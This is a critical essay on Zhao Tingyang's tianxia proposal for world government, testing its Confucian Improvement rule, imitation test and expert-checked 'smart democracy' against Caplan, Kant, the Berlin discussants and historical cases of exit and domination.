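In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Bryan Caplan expects a totalitarian world government to last longer than past totalitarian states did. He argues that those states usually ended because of their own leaders. Founders such as Stalin and Mao kept power until they died, but their successors had less faith in the system, and richer and freer countries abroad made that faith harder to keep. The leaders of a world government would have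 no such countries to compare with their own.

He guessed that there was a 5 percent chance of such a government arising within a thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more. Nobody has the evidence to support such an exact figure. His reasoning is more useful, especially his warning that people who propose a world government to prevent other catastrophes might create this one.

China after Mao offers some support for his argument. Deng Xiaoping visited Japan and Singapore in 1978, shortly before he began to open the Chinese economy, and what he saw there impressed him. He had other reasons for reform, including poverty at home. But it is easier to tell colleagues that a policy has failed when a neighbour has tried something else and succeeded.

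The effect on ordinary people is less certain. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) compared East Germans who could receive West German television with people around Dresden, who mostly could not. The viewers were more content with their government, which is the opposite of what we would expect if comparison bred discontent. This was apparently because the programmes entertained them and made life in East Germany easier to bear.

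Having a way out seems to have mattered more. Nearly three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. When Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans in September 1989, tens of thousands left that way, protests grew at home, and the wall opened in November. The exodus depended on another country being willing to take them in.

Having a large number of states would not be enough by itself to protect people. In George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), three superstates are permanently at war, and all three are tyrannies of much the same kind. Their subjects have foreign enemies but nowhere better to flee to and nothing better to compare their lives with. An outside protects people only if it differs from their own state, so Zhao's sub-states would have to differ from one another to offer that protection.

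Caplan's argument concerns how long a despotism would last, not how likely tianxia is to become one. Zhao could accept it and still insist that his other safeguards would prevent despotism. He would then have to be very sure of them, because removing the outside also removes one of the main ways people have escaped or outlasted bad governments.

### Who is left over inside?

Zhao's argument ends with the claim that nobody will count as a foreigner. Joyce Liu, a scholar at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University in Taiwan, doubts that an order can achieve this by declaring it. In *Wired Tianxia, wounded borders* (2025), Liu, Neilson and colleagues think it unlikely that a digitally connected tianxia could make people live in harmony like relatives in one household. They expect resentment to persist under the surface because of history and fears about power between states. Their examples include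 digital firewalls and the treatment of migrants.

Zhao could accept much of this criticism, since a state that builds a firewall divides people into insiders and outsiders and so already fails his test. The treatment of migrants is a harder problem for him. Under China's household registration system, millions of rural migrants to cities have had less access to schools and public services there than registered residents, even though they are citizens of the same country. Zhao's proposed freedom to live and work in any sub-state would mean little if newcomers lacked the rights of existing residents.

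In her 2026 book, Liu treats tianxia as an imperial way of thinking. The last part, titled "Outside of Tianxia?", is about tianxia's cracks and surplus. One chapter discusses Fang Yizhi, a seventeenth-century scholar whom she presents as a critic from within. When the Ming dynasty fell, Fang refused to serve the Qing and became a Buddhist monk. The monastery gave him a kind of refuge inside the empire for two decades, but that refuge depended on the government's tolerance. He died in 1671 after the authorities arrested him.

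Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had herself been stateless, argued in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) that once humanity is completely organized, a person who loses a home and political status is expelled from humanity. Earlier outcasts could hope that another community would take them in. An order that includes everyone has to decide what to do with people it will not tolerate, and those people have no other community to go to.

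Zhao's 2009 account offers a possible solution, since it allows a peaceful nation to associate with the order without requiring it to join. The new tianxia could make that status permanent and guarantee that associated countries may take in anyone who wants to leave the order. These countries would not need to be enemies, and people inside the order would still have somewhere to go and another system to compare with their own. But Zhao would then have to give up his claim that peace is impossible while anything remains outside the order.

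## Can an ethic of minimizing mutual harm restrain a ruler?

A world authority would have no neighbours to restrain it, so it would have to restrain itself unless its subjects could. Zhao proposes an ethic under which everyone, including rulers, puts good relations ahead of private advantage. Kant described a despot as a ruler who treats the public will as his private will, and a ruler who lived by Zhao's ethic could hardly do that. But a powerful ruler would need a reason to live by it. His subjects would also have to be free under it, and he could treat them well without giving them freedom.

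### Less hostility, shared gains

Economists usually call people rational if they pursue their own interests effectively. Zhao calls this individual rationality, and in the Berlin discussion he published with colleagues, he says he wants to supplement it, not replace it. He adds collective rationality, which communities need to make joint decisions, and relational rationality, which people in conflict need. A relationally rational person reduces mutual hostility before seeking gains that others will not share.

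Hostility can fall because a ruler stops mistreating people or because the people stop resisting. In 1963 Martin Luther King was jailed in Birmingham, Alabama, for marching against segregation, and from jail he answered eight clergymen who had criticized the protests. He complained that white moderates preferred a peace without tension to one with justice, and argued that protesters only expose tension that already exists. If reducing hostility comes first, the clergymen seem to have the better case, at least in the short run. Zhao therefore needs a further rule about who benefits from peace.

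That rule is Confucian Improvement, which requires a gain for everybody. The usual standard, Pareto improvement, lets one person take the whole gain as long as nobody loses. Zhao bases his rule on a saying of Confucius, which he translates as "to be established iff let others established" ("iff" means "if and only if"). The translation is stronger than the original. Confucius said that a good person who wishes to establish himself also establishes others, but he did not claim that nobody can succeed alone.

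Zhao has changed the rule over the years. His 2009 article states it for any two players, X and Y, whose fortunes are tied together. X benefits if Y benefits and loses if Y loses, so X's best strategy is always to help Y, and vice versa. *A Political Philosophy of World*, an earlier draft of the article, has "if and only if" in place of each "if". The difference is smaller than it looks, because a rule for any two players still holds when X and Y change places.

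By 2019 the rule covered everyone and mentioned only gains. Under this rule, one person's interests improve if and only if everybody else's necessarily improve too. Zhao considered this equivalent to a Pareto improvement for each person at the same time, but the two are not quite equivalent. In a society where the rule always holds, a ruler could never profit from his subjects' losses. A Pareto improvement describes only a single change, so a government could make one this year and still rob its subjects the next.

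A ruler would be far better restrained if his fortunes were tied to other people's, but such ties are rare. In his exchange with Debray (Zhao and Debray), Zhao gave the coronavirus pandemic as an example, since nobody is safe from a contagious disease until everyone is. Yet even in the pandemic, countries fared differently. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of vaccine, while rich countries were already giving third doses.

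### The imitation test

Zhao defends relational rationality with a thought experiment that he calls an imitation test. Zhao describes it in his essay for a general audience:

1. All players begin in a lawless condition and pursue only their own interests.
2. They copy whatever strategies succeed, so no strategy gives anyone a lasting advantage.
3. The copying ends when everybody knows every successful strategy and all are "equally smart or equally stupid".
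4. A strategy is irrational if it harms its users once everybody has copied it, and rational if it still rewards them.

Hostility fails the test because a hostile player eventually meets others who have learned to be just as hostile. Zhao thinks that only putting coexistence first provokes no retaliation and so still works when others copy it. In 2009 he applied the test to whole political traditions and argued that Western politics, which begins with separate individuals and ends in empires, would backfire if every nation imitated it.

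The test resembles Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could will as universal laws. Kant's example was a man who borrows money on a promise he does not mean to keep. If everybody did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the trick would stop working. Kant thinks the man acts wrongly even if nobody copies him. In Zhao's test, however, hostility is irrational because other players actually copy it in retaliation. His argument therefore works only against people whom others can copy.

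A world authority's subjects may notice that it succeeds by taxing and commanding everyone, but they can't copy it, because there is room for only one such power. Zhao could treat the copying as purely hypothetical, as Kant does. Domination would then fail the test, because people can't all dominate one another. But Zhao would no longer be able to explain why a self-interested ruler should care about the result.

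A strategy can also pass the test without being stable. Suppose two players each get 3 if both are peaceful and 1 if both are hostile. If only one is hostile, he gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Peacefulness passes, since everyone does better when all are peaceful than when all are hostile. But one hostile player among peaceful ones gets 5 instead of 3. Zhao calls his strategy evolutionarily stable, a term that John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced into biology in 1973 for a strategy that rare newcomers who behave differently cannot beat. Peacefulness meets that standard only if peaceful players retaliate against hostile ones.

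If the same two players meet repeatedly, and the victim responds to one hostile act with hostility in every later round, the aggressor gets 5 once and 1 in each round after that. He then does at least as well by staying peaceful, which gives him 3 every round, provided he values each round at least half as much as the one before it. But if the victim is so weak that the aggressor still gets 4 in every later round, the aggressor does better by attacking, however much he values the future. Zhao relies on "unbearable retaliation" to make people let one another live, but subjects may be too weak to retaliate that severely against a ruler.

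### Ninety for the ruler, ten for the subject

Suppose next that a ruler wants to follow Zhao's rule. The numbers below are invented and stand for whatever the ruler and his subject value. At the start, the ruler has 90 and his subject has 10.

| Change | Ruler | Subject | Pareto improvement? | Confucian Improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler keeps the whole gain | 91 | 10 | Yes | No, the subject gains nothing |
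| Both gain | 95 | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| A reform divides things more equally | 60 | 40 | No, the ruler loses | No, the ruler loses |

The rule restrains the ruler by forbidding him to take anything from the subject or to keep all of a gain for himself. Few despots have kept to these limits. But the rule lets him move to 95 and 12, which increases his lead from 80 to 83 and leaves him in command. It also lets him refuse the reform because he would lose by it. Requiring that everyone gain therefore gives the dominant party a veto over any reform that would end his dominance.

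Walter Pfannkuche, a philosopher at the University of Kassel, made a similar objection in Berlin. He said that Pareto improvements cannot be a standard of justice, because even slavery allows them. A master might feed his slaves better and get more work out of them, and since both sides gain, this would be a Confucian Improvement too. Pfannkuche added that a capitalist can reach his goals by giving other people jobs and wages, but this does not make the society just. He thought survival, mutual benefit and stability were too weak and vague to determine who should get what.

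In his reply, as Zhao and colleagues report it, Zhao conceded that a gain for everyone does not guarantee a fully just society. He suspected that Pfannkuche had equality in mind, and complained that philosophers have attached so many conflicting demands to equality that none of them can succeed. He still considered his rule better than Pareto's, and better than the Kaldor–Hicks standard, under which a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do.

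Zhao is right that his rule protects the weak better than Kaldor–Hicks does. If a ruler has 90 and a subject has 10, a change that leaves the ruler with 120 and the subject with nothing would satisfy Kaldor–Hicks, because the ruler gains enough to repay the subject. Zhao's rule forbids it. But a reform that leaves the ruler with 60 and the subject with 45 would also satisfy Kaldor–Hicks, since the subject gains 35 and the ruler loses only 30. Zhao's rule forbids that too, because it protects whatever people already have, and the ruler has the most.

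This is hard to reconcile with Zhao's other statement to Pfannkuche, that relational rationality rules out cases where the winner takes nearly everything. His example was a split of 1.8 and 0.2, which is the same nine-to-one ratio as 90 and 10. His rule might prevent a ruler from creating such a division by making his subjects worse off, but it also prevents anyone from undoing an existing one if that would make the ruler worse off.

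When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament granted the slave owners £20 million, about 40 percent of the government's annual spending. The people they had enslaved received no money, and most had to keep working for their former owners until 1838. Under a rule that the owners had to gain too, Parliament could not have freed anyone without some such payment, and the owners could have held out for more.

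A defender of Zhao can point out that reform often creates new benefits. If free people work better than oppressed ones, a reform might lead to 92 and 48, and both sides would gain, as they do from many economic reforms. Power is harder to share, because a ruler has power over his subjects to the extent that they can't refuse him, so he loses some of it if they become more able to refuse. They could offer him wealth or a safe retirement in return, but he might prefer to stay in office.

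Everyone else would also have a veto, which would make the rule hard to use even in a society without a dominant party. From 1652 a single deputy could block the Polish parliament's laws and end its session, and foreign powers paid deputies to do so. Parliament abolished the veto in 1791, but by 1795 Poland's neighbours had divided up the whole country. If a world authority could act only when each of billions of people gained, it would either do almost nothing or decide for itself who had gained.

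Luise Müller asked in Berlin what baseline people should use to measure an advantage. Suppose a ruler first cuts what his subject has from 10 to 5, then raises it to 7 and takes a little more for himself. The last step is a Confucian Improvement if the baseline is 5, but not if it is 10. A ruler who chooses the baseline can therefore satisfy the rule by returning part of what he took.

### Who would make the ruler comply?

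Müller's main question was how cooperation of this kind could begin and remain stable. She used Rousseau's example of a stag hunt. Each hunter can catch a hare alone, but they can catch a stag only together, so a hunter who waits for the stag goes hungry if the others run after hares. Everyone would be better off cooperating, but each hunter needs some assurance that the others will. She asked whether that assurance could arise spontaneously, or only from a central power that punishes those who refuse to cooperate.

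Zhao argued that to exist is to want to go on existing, and that nobody exists except together with others. He concluded that people must above all avoid the risk of attack, and therefore that any improvement has to benefit everyone. He had no practical strategy, and he admitted that the argument is theoretical and does not show which policies would work.

It also proves less than he needs. To avoid attack, a ruler has to satisfy the people who could attack him, and these are seldom all of his subjects. According to the historian Cassius Dio, the Roman emperor Septimius Severus advised his two sons on his deathbed to live in harmony, make the soldiers rich and despise everybody else. That was cold advice, but it follows from Zhao's premise about as well as Confucian Improvement does. (The elder son had the younger one killed within a year.)

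Müller suggested that a central power could punish people who broke the rules. But if the ethic depends on a central power to make everybody else comply, it cannot also restrain that power.

Pfannkuche doubted that relational rationality was needed at all. The philosophers J. L. Mackie and David Gauthier had argued that self-interested people do best by keeping agreements with others who keep theirs, because nobody will cooperate with a cheat. Zhao replied that individual rationality divides what there is, while good relations produce something extra, so that one and one make three. He gave examples from Chinese villages, where neighbours used to help build one another's houses without pay, take turns bringing in the harvest, and give newlyweds money to set up a home, and nobody kept exact accounts. He said these customs have faded since capitalism spread in the 1990s.

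The villages show that people can cooperate generously for a long time with no ruler to enforce it. But a villager who helps with his neighbour's roof will need help with his own, whereas a world authority with its own revenue and soldiers would not depend on any particular village in this way.

### Morality among the weak

Stefan Gosepath, a philosopher at the Free University of Berlin, agreed that people who think far enough ahead would look for terms that everyone can accept. But he argued that if one party is strong enough to rule the others for a long time, its rational choice is to keep them down. An effective ideology can make the arrangement look legitimate, and a shrewd ruler can give small favours to people who submit. Gosepath concluded that Confucian Improvement lacks a moral requirement that would guarantee equal gains, or gains that bring everyone up to an equal level.

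Zhao said he completely agreed about the danger. He mentioned Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which raises the possibility that civilizations on different planets have no morality towards one another. He said that morality exists only in societies where everybody is weak, and that Nietzsche was right that only the weak need it. He thanked God that all human beings are weak and called this a lucky feature of human existence.

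He also defended the modesty of his rule. He compared complete equality to the heat death of the universe, a final state in which nothing more can happen, and warned that too much enthusiasm for equality might destroy civilization. Confucian Improvement is meant only to avoid the failures of individualism, such as free riding and the overuse of shared resources. This is a reply to Gosepath's demand for equal welfare, but it doesn't help against lasting domination.

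The remark about weakness is a more serious problem for Zhao's theory than Gosepath's objection. Zhao wants an authority strong enough to control nuclear weapons and resist a superpower. If morality depends on every party being weak, such an authority would be the only party in the world that didn't need morality.

In 416 BC, during its long war with Sparta, Athens ordered the small island of Melos to submit. In Thucydides' account, the Melians argued, much as Zhao might, that Athens had its own reasons to preserve fair treatment, because it might one day fall and need mercy itself. The Athenians answered that justice matters only between parties of equal strength. When Melos surrendered after a siege, they killed the men and enslaved the women and children. Twelve years later Athens lost the war, and its people feared the same fate. The Melians were right about the risk because Athens had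 a rival, but a world authority would have none.

Zhao could reply that even a world authority consists of weak people. Its leaders sleep, grow old and depend on thousands of officials to carry out their orders. When the Romanian army changed sides in December 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power within hours. So no ruler is as strong as an alien civilization might be. But this weakness gives rulers a reason to please the people they depend on, as Severus had seen. It protects everyone else only if soldiers and officials refuse to act against the public, and Romania's army changed sides only after Ceaușescu had ruled for 24 years.

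### Kant's standard

In a 1797 passage that Fang quotes, Kant recognized only one right that everyone has by birth, the right to freedom. He defined freedom as "independence from being constrained by another's choice", as far as it is compatible with everyone else's freedom under a universal law (6:237). So he would not have measured a subject's position by what the subject has.

We therefore cannot tell from the figures of 90 and 10 whether the subject is free. In his 1793 essay *On the Common Saying*, usually called *Theory and Practice*, Kant considers equality before the law compatible with the greatest inequality of possessions. He does not object to a difference in wealth if the richer and the poorer man can each coerce the other through public law and in no other way. But a subject with 40 is not free if his ruler can take the 40 back whenever he likes. Pfannkuche and Gosepath were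 asking for something Kant did not require, so Zhao could have cited Kant against them.

Kant is much less helpful to Zhao on slavery. Kant holds that no contract or conquest can make a person cease to be his own master. Nobody may be kept like a domestic animal, for any use the owner chooses, even if the owner promises not to maim or kill him. This holds even if both sides gain. When Frederick Douglass was a boy enslaved in Baltimore in the 1820s, his mistress began teaching him to read. Her kindness improved his life, but he had no right to more lessons when her husband ordered her to stop.

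This explains why Kant's worst case is a well-meaning government. Under a paternal government, he writes, the ruler treats his subjects as children who cannot tell what is good for them. They depend on his judgment for how they should be happy, and on his kindness for whether he wants them to be happy at all. Kant calls this the greatest despotism thinkable (8:290–291) because it cancels all of their freedom and leaves them with no rights. A cruel ruler may violate rights that his subjects can still claim, but subjects under a paternal constitution have none to claim, however generous their ruler is.

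Kant also thinks happiness cannot be the basis of law. People disagree about what it consists of and keep changing their minds, so no general rule can secure it for everyone. The law should instead guarantee each person the freedom to seek it in his own way, as long as he leaves others the same freedom. Fang adds that people under a paternal government would never learn to judge public affairs for themselves, and so could not press the government to reform. The Kant Lexicon points out that separating the powers of government would not solve the problem.

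Kant's ranking of a kind guardian below a mass murderer makes sense only as a measure of how much freedom a constitution takes away, and most people would rather live under the guardian. Paternal governments have also had successes. Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990, openly defended interfering in his citizens' private lives, and during his rule Singapore went from poverty to wealth. But Singaporeans could emigrate, and the country had to attract foreign trade and investment, so mistakes had consequences for Lee that a world authority might not face.

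### Who decides what counts as a gain?

Kant's objection raises a question that the arithmetic of Confucian Improvement obscured, which is who decides whether a change makes a person better off. If the ruler decides, the rule permits the government Kant describes, in which subjects wait to be told what their happiness consists of. If each person decides for himself, the rule requires everyone's consent, and a single objector can block any change.

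Zhao leans towards letting someone other than the public decide what is good for people. He told Pfannkuche that *minxin*, "people's hearts", can differ from what people want, and compared this to a teacher trying to give students knowledge that is good for them but may not be what they want to learn. He fears that the world will exhaust itself if it follows most people's desires. The voting scheme he presented earlier in the meeting would let expert committees overrule the public.

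The fear is reasonable, and Kant's test of a just law is whether a whole people could possibly agree to it, even if they would refuse it at present. His example is a war tax. If it falls on everyone in proportion, subjects may not call it unjust merely because they think the war unnecessary. If the government taxes some landowners and exempts others of the same class, the whole people could never agree to the tax.

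Kant and Zhao therefore both allow a government to overrule what people want, Kant for the sake of a legal order that protects everyone's freedom and Zhao for the sake of what people need. The comparison with teaching is also incomplete, because students accept a teacher's authority for a few years so that they can later do without it, and Zhao mentions no point at which the peoples of the world could do without the government's authority.

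### The world as a family

The older parts of Zhao's theory are openly paternal. In 2009 Zhao wrote that world peace is impossible unless world governance follows the family model. In his 2006 article, he described the Son of Heaven as born to have all under heaven "as his home", as naturally as any man has a home of his own. Kant considered it a mark of a despot to treat the country as his own property. The Son of Heaven needs the peoples' support, but his rule would still be paternal if he had it.

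Gosepath objects that Confucian ethics models the ruler on a father, who is assumed to know best what is good for his family. The ruler should consider the people's wishes, but only as one considers the wishes of small children. If the people really know so little, they cannot judge whether he leads them well, which is a serious problem for a theory that rests a ruler's legitimacy on the people's approval. If they know enough to judge him, it is hard to see why they had to obey him in the first place, although people who know a great deal may still need an authority to settle their disputes.

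Zarrow quotes one critic, the political scientist June Teufel Dreyer, who describes tianxia as a hierarchy among unequals with China at the centre and Confucian benevolence as the principle of government. Zhao denies wanting Chinese dominance, but a benevolent hierarchy would be paternal whichever country or institution stood at the top.

Kant contrasts paternal government with what he calls patriotic government, which he also describes in family terms. Under patriotic government everyone, including the head of state, regards the commonwealth as a mother's womb and the land as the ground from which he grew, which all have inherited and must pass on. The ruler is therefore one of the children, and nobody is the parent. Zhao's image of the world as a home for all peoples could easily take this form, but siblings also quarrel, so he would then need a law with authority over them all.

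Kant also did not apply his own standard to everyone, so his principle is a better guide than his use of it. In the same essay he assumes that a wife must obey her husband. He denies the vote to all women, and also to servants and hired labourers because, he says, they are not their own masters. Much of the population would thus have lived under laws that other people made.

Zhao has moved some way towards that principle. He told Gosepath that hierarchy is a serious fault in Confucian ethics, and that he rebuilt the theory partly to remove it and the dominance of the centre. Hans Feger, who chaired the Berlin meeting, said that Chinese tradition defines people by their relationships and duties rather than as self-governing individuals, and that Confucian values had thus helped autocrats stay in power. Zhao agreed that the lack of a concept of autonomy had brought China many disasters, and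 said that Chinese philosophy should adopt one because a good society needs it.

Zhao's best answer to the charge of paternalism is a revised Golden Rule. Under the traditional rule, people should not do to others what they would not want for themselves. In his conversation with Hanafi, Zhao objects that this gives the person acting the sole authority to decide what is good. He rewrites it as "Never do to others what others would not like you to do to them." A ruler who followed this version could not impose his own idea of happiness on anybody.

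Zhao's new rule conflicts with the comparison to teaching, since teachers regularly make students do things they dislike. It is also too broad to govern by. Kant remarked in 1785 that a criminal could use the old Golden Rule to argue against the judge who punishes him, and Zhao's version gives the criminal a stronger argument, because he does not want to go to prison. A ruler would have to honor some refusals and override others. If the world authority alone decides which, its subjects are again treated like children, and a promise to minimize harm gives them no way to contest its decision.

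## Who could correct the world authority?

Subjects who cannot contest bad decisions may eventually revolt, and Zhao wants an order in which they never need to revolt. The exchange between Zhao and Debray describes tianxia as self-regulating and able to renew itself continuously, without violent breaks. But an order can renew itself only if somebody notices when its rulers go wrong and can make them change course. Kant expected the public to do this by discussing politics freely. Zhao thinks such a public is too easy to manipulate. He judges rulers by whether they have the people's hearts, and he proposes a voting scheme in which experts make the final decision.

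### How Kant expected rulers to improve

Kant did not expect rulers to correct themselves, because he thought possessing power "unavoidably corrupts the free judgement of reason" (8:369). Separating the government from the lawmakers helps, but Fang points out that Kant did not consider this enough. A parliament can refuse the government's requests, but its members may stop doing so. Kant wrote that if they kept complying, it would be a sure sign that the people had become corrupt (6:322).

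On Fang's reconstruction, the main safeguard is therefore the people's political judgement, which they acquire by arguing in public. Kant wrote in 1784 that a person alone finds it hard to stop letting others think for him, but that a public will almost inevitably enlighten itself if its rulers leave it free. People who discuss a law learn how it affects them and how many others object to it. Once objection is widespread, a ruler has reason to give way before anyone takes up arms. Kant called free speech "the sole palladium of the people's rights" (8:304), after the statue that the Trojans believed protected their city.

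Kant also proposed a test he called publicity, by which a plan is unjust if the ruler has to hide it because everyone would resist it once they knew. When the Nixon administration began bombing Cambodia in 1969, for example, it kept the raids secret from the American public, partly because it expected protests. Fang observes that a ruler can foresee such resistance only from experience of people opposing similar measures. Where people have long been silent, a ruler could announce an unjust law without fear, and the law would pass the test.

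### A public for the whole world

Fang thinks this mechanism weakens in a world state because power is remote and its decisions are abstract. Villagers whose well runs dry know whom to blame if the mayor sold the water, but they may never trace the problem to a clause in a world law on groundwater prices. Fang worries most that rulers could quietly change the basic principles of the system, in what Kant called "furtive politics". People with a particular grievance would then find it very hard to fight the system as a whole.

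Fang's evidence on size comes from towns. McDonnell found in *Municipality size, political efficacy and political participation* (2020) that people in smaller municipalities take more part in local politics and feel more able to influence it.

Size may also have advantages. *Municipal size and local democracy*, which covers more than 9,000 municipalities in 15 Latin American countries, found signs of a trade-off between participation and political competition. Together with McDonnell's result, this suggests that larger places have less participation but more competitive elections, and a strong opposition can also correct a government.

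Participation is only loosely linked to a country's size. More than 640 million people voted in India's 2024 election, about two-thirds of the electorate. In France, about half of voters took part in the European Parliament election in June 2024, and two-thirds voted in the national parliamentary election three weeks later, presumably because they thought the national parliament mattered more. A world authority that taxed people and controlled their energy supply might therefore get plenty of attention, at least when its actions noticeably affected them. This weakens Fang's point about distance more than his point about abstract decisions.

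Fang also considers the reply that world citizens could form a public, citing the philosopher James Bohman. Habermas found support for this idea in Kant's remark that people everywhere now feel a violation of right in any one place (8:360). Fang answers that Kant was writing about a league of separate states, in which world opinion may help prevent wars, and that restraining a supreme power would take a much stronger public. He adds that Habermas conceded in the 1990s that no global public sphere existed yet, because it would need structures that let people far apart discuss the same subjects at the same time.

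The campaign against King Leopold II of Belgium gives some support to both sides. From 1904 the Congo Reform Association, led by the former shipping clerk E. D. Morel, told audiences in Britain and America about forced labour and killings in Leopold's private colony. In 1908 Leopold had to hand the colony over to the Belgian state. Thousands of people cared about abuses on a continent they had never seen. But Morel worked from Britain, out of Leopold's reach, and the British government put pressure on Belgium. Under a world authority with no outside, critics would have no foreign country to work from and no foreign government to support them.

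Fang fears that the public would lose interest, but Zhao fears that an interested public would judge wrongly. In his 2021 Chinese-language essay *A Feasible Smart Democracy*, Zhao recalls that the Greek agora was a market as well as a place for debate. He argues that debate easily becomes a market of opinions, in which rumours and prejudices attract more people than reasons do. He thinks internet platforms have made this worse, because they track what people like and promote political values along with clothes and hairstyles. He calls the result "publicracy", in which manufactured opinion replaces the people's own. He argues against Habermas that better debate would not solve this, because people can lose an argument without changing their values.

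Anyone who has watched a false story spread online will find some of this argument convincing. But it also lets a ruler answer any criticism by saying that his critics are repeating what an algorithm told them.

### People's hearts

If public opinion is so unreliable, Zhao needs another way to tell whether a ruler is legitimate. His standard is *minxin*, people's hearts, meaning general acceptance of what is good for people generally. In the Berlin discussion that Zhao and colleagues published, Pfannkuche argued that this definition is circular. He reconstructed Zhao's reasoning in three steps:

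1. A system of rules is legitimate if everyone agrees to it, but that is impossible.
2. It is therefore legitimate if most people agree to it, but a majority may not choose what is best for the public or for individuals.
3. It is therefore legitimate only if it expresses people's hearts.

But "people's hearts" refers to laws that are good for everyone and that everyone will therefore accept. So the third step requires unanimity, which was ruled out as impossible in the first step.

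Zhao admitted that his basic assumptions are circular. He said he once feared circular arguments but now thinks that perhaps no philosophical theory can avoid them, because logic is the law of mathematics and not of life. He added that even in mathematics, the basic concepts of David Hilbert's geometry explain one another.

The comparison with Hilbert does not help Zhao much. Hilbert's axioms specify how points and lines relate without defining what they are, but mathematicians can still check whether a given set of objects satisfies the axioms. Nobody has a similar way to check whether a government has the people's hearts. Suppose a world authority rations air travel and 60 percent of people oppose it. The authority can claim that it has the people's hearts because rationing is good for everyone, and that the opposition shows only what people want. Its opponents can claim that it has lost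 the people's hearts, and Zhao's definition gives them no way to settle the dispute.

Christian Neuhäuser, a philosopher at the Technical University of Dortmund, asked in Berlin by what procedure anyone could obtain *minxin* (people's hearts) worldwide. Zhao described no procedure. He said that *minxin* accords with reason and covers what everyone needs, which is much less than what people want. But in *Rumo a uma democracia esperta* ("Toward a Smart Democracy"), Zhao (2024) writes that the heart explains people's values, often irrationally. He adds that no heart has a reason to yield to another, because there is no universal ranking of values. If people's hearts accord with reason, experts could work out what they contain without asking anybody. But if hearts differ as deeply as he says in 2024, there may be no common standard on the questions that divide people most.

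### Jizi's five votes

Zhao told the Berlin meeting that the politics of a future tianxia would need the help of "smart democracy". He takes the idea from the "Great Plan", a chapter of the ancient *Book of Documents*. According to legend, the chapter's ideas come from Jizi, an uncle of the Shang king. After the Zhou overthrew the Shang, Jizi declined to serve their king, Wu, but gave him nine strategies for ruling. One of them explains how to decide doubtful matters of state. Zhao accepts that later writers probably put the text together, that it was not about democracy, and that the Zhou never used this part of it.

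Jizi's scheme has five votes. The king has one, the ministers have one between them, and the people have one. The other two come from heaven, through two divinations. Zhao summarizes the scheme in four rules:

| Rule | Human votes | Divinations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three in favour | Both in favour | The best choice |
| 2 | Only one in favour | Both in favour | Usable with caution |
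| 3 | Even if all three are in favour | One against | Doubtful: perhaps acceptable at home, too risky abroad |
| 4 | Even if all three are in favour | Both against | Not feasible |

Zhao explains that people then trusted divination much as people now trust science, and that diviners were respected experts with long experience of human affairs. He concludes that Jizi wanted knowledge to outweigh desire.

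The scheme would have limited a king, since he could do nothing that both divinations opposed. But under the second rule, he could override his ministers and the whole people if both divinations favoured him. The original passage begins with the selection and appointment of the diviners. In a monarchy the king presumably did this himself, so he would have chosen the only people who could stop him.

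### Two rounds of voting

The modern version has no king or ministers, so three votes remain, one for the public and two for experts. In the first round, everyone may cast one vote for a proposal or candidate and one against. The option with the highest net approval wins. For example, an option with 51 percent for and 31 percent against scores 20, so it loses to one with 41 percent for and 11 percent against, which scores 30. In a tie, the option with more votes in favour wins.

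Zhao hopes that the negative vote will protect minorities. In his example, plan A gives everyone a gain of *N*, while plan B gives 51 percent of people *N* + 1 and the other 49 percent *N* − 1. With one vote each, B wins. B can also win under his rule if everyone votes for the plan that gives them more and against the other, because B then scores 51 − 49 = 2 and A scores 49 − 51 = −2. A wins if at least 5 of the 51 percent decline to vote against a plan that benefits them too, because its score is then at least 3. The rule therefore protects a minority only if some of the majority show restraint, though not many have to.

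The negative vote would also show how many people oppose the winner. Zhao asked the economist Jean-Paul Tchang how the 2017 French presidential election would have gone under this rule. Tchang guessed that Emmanuel Macron would still have won, but that every candidate would probably have had a negative score. A ruler with such a score could hardly claim that only a few troublemakers opposed him. The negative vote would give the public part of what Kant wanted from free discussion, because it would make general opposition visible without a revolt.

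In the second round, a science committee and a humanities committee vote on what the public has chosen, again casting votes for and against. Zhao describes this as a separation of powers in which the people decide what is desirable and the committees decide what is feasible. If one committee withholds its support, the proposal waits "until conditions are right". If both reject it, the public has to propose another plan. The government carries out whatever passes.

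The experts cannot impose a plan of their own, so they have less power than the paternal ruler Kant feared. But the line between the desirable and the feasible is hard to draw. Suppose the public votes to stop burning coal within five years. Engineers can estimate how much electricity would cost and how often the power would fail. Whether cleaner air is worth the expense and the outages depends on what people value, so a committee that called the plan infeasible might simply be unwilling to accept them. In 2024 Zhao widened the test, so that a choice must be "rationally acceptable" as well as practicable, and experts could reject almost anything on that ground.

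The humanities committee has a further problem. Zhao says in the same 2021 essay that the humanities have few truths as universal as those of mathematics or science, and that facts alone cannot prove what a society ought to do. Yet he describes the members of both committees as voting on behalf of knowledge. A historian can warn the public that similar plans have failed, but it is less clear what knowledge would entitle him to forbid another attempt.

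### A vote to curb the committees

Suppose the committees have blocked popular reforms for years, and someone proposes letting the public overrule them. The numbers below are invented.

| Voters | For | Against | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 70% | 20% | +50 |
| Science committee | 25% | 65% | −40 |
| Humanities committee | 30% | 60% | −30 |

The proposal passes the first round easily, but the committees reject it in the second. Under Zhao's rules, the public must then come up with another plan, which the same committees will also vote on. Their members may sincerely believe that the public would make worse decisions without them, as Kant would expect of people whose power had affected their judgement.

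If the humanities committee had voted in favour, the proposal would have had to wait until conditions were right. Zhao does not say who decides when they are, so either committee could postpone a reform of its own powers indefinitely. His later version has only one scientific committee, which includes philosophers, economists and historians, and its rejection alone is enough to end a proposal.

The public could try to elect leaders who promised to curb the experts, but the committee also examines the candidates who win the first round, so it could reject those leaders. Zhao told Luise Müller in Berlin that he wanted constitutional questions, too, to be decided by knowledge rather than opinion.

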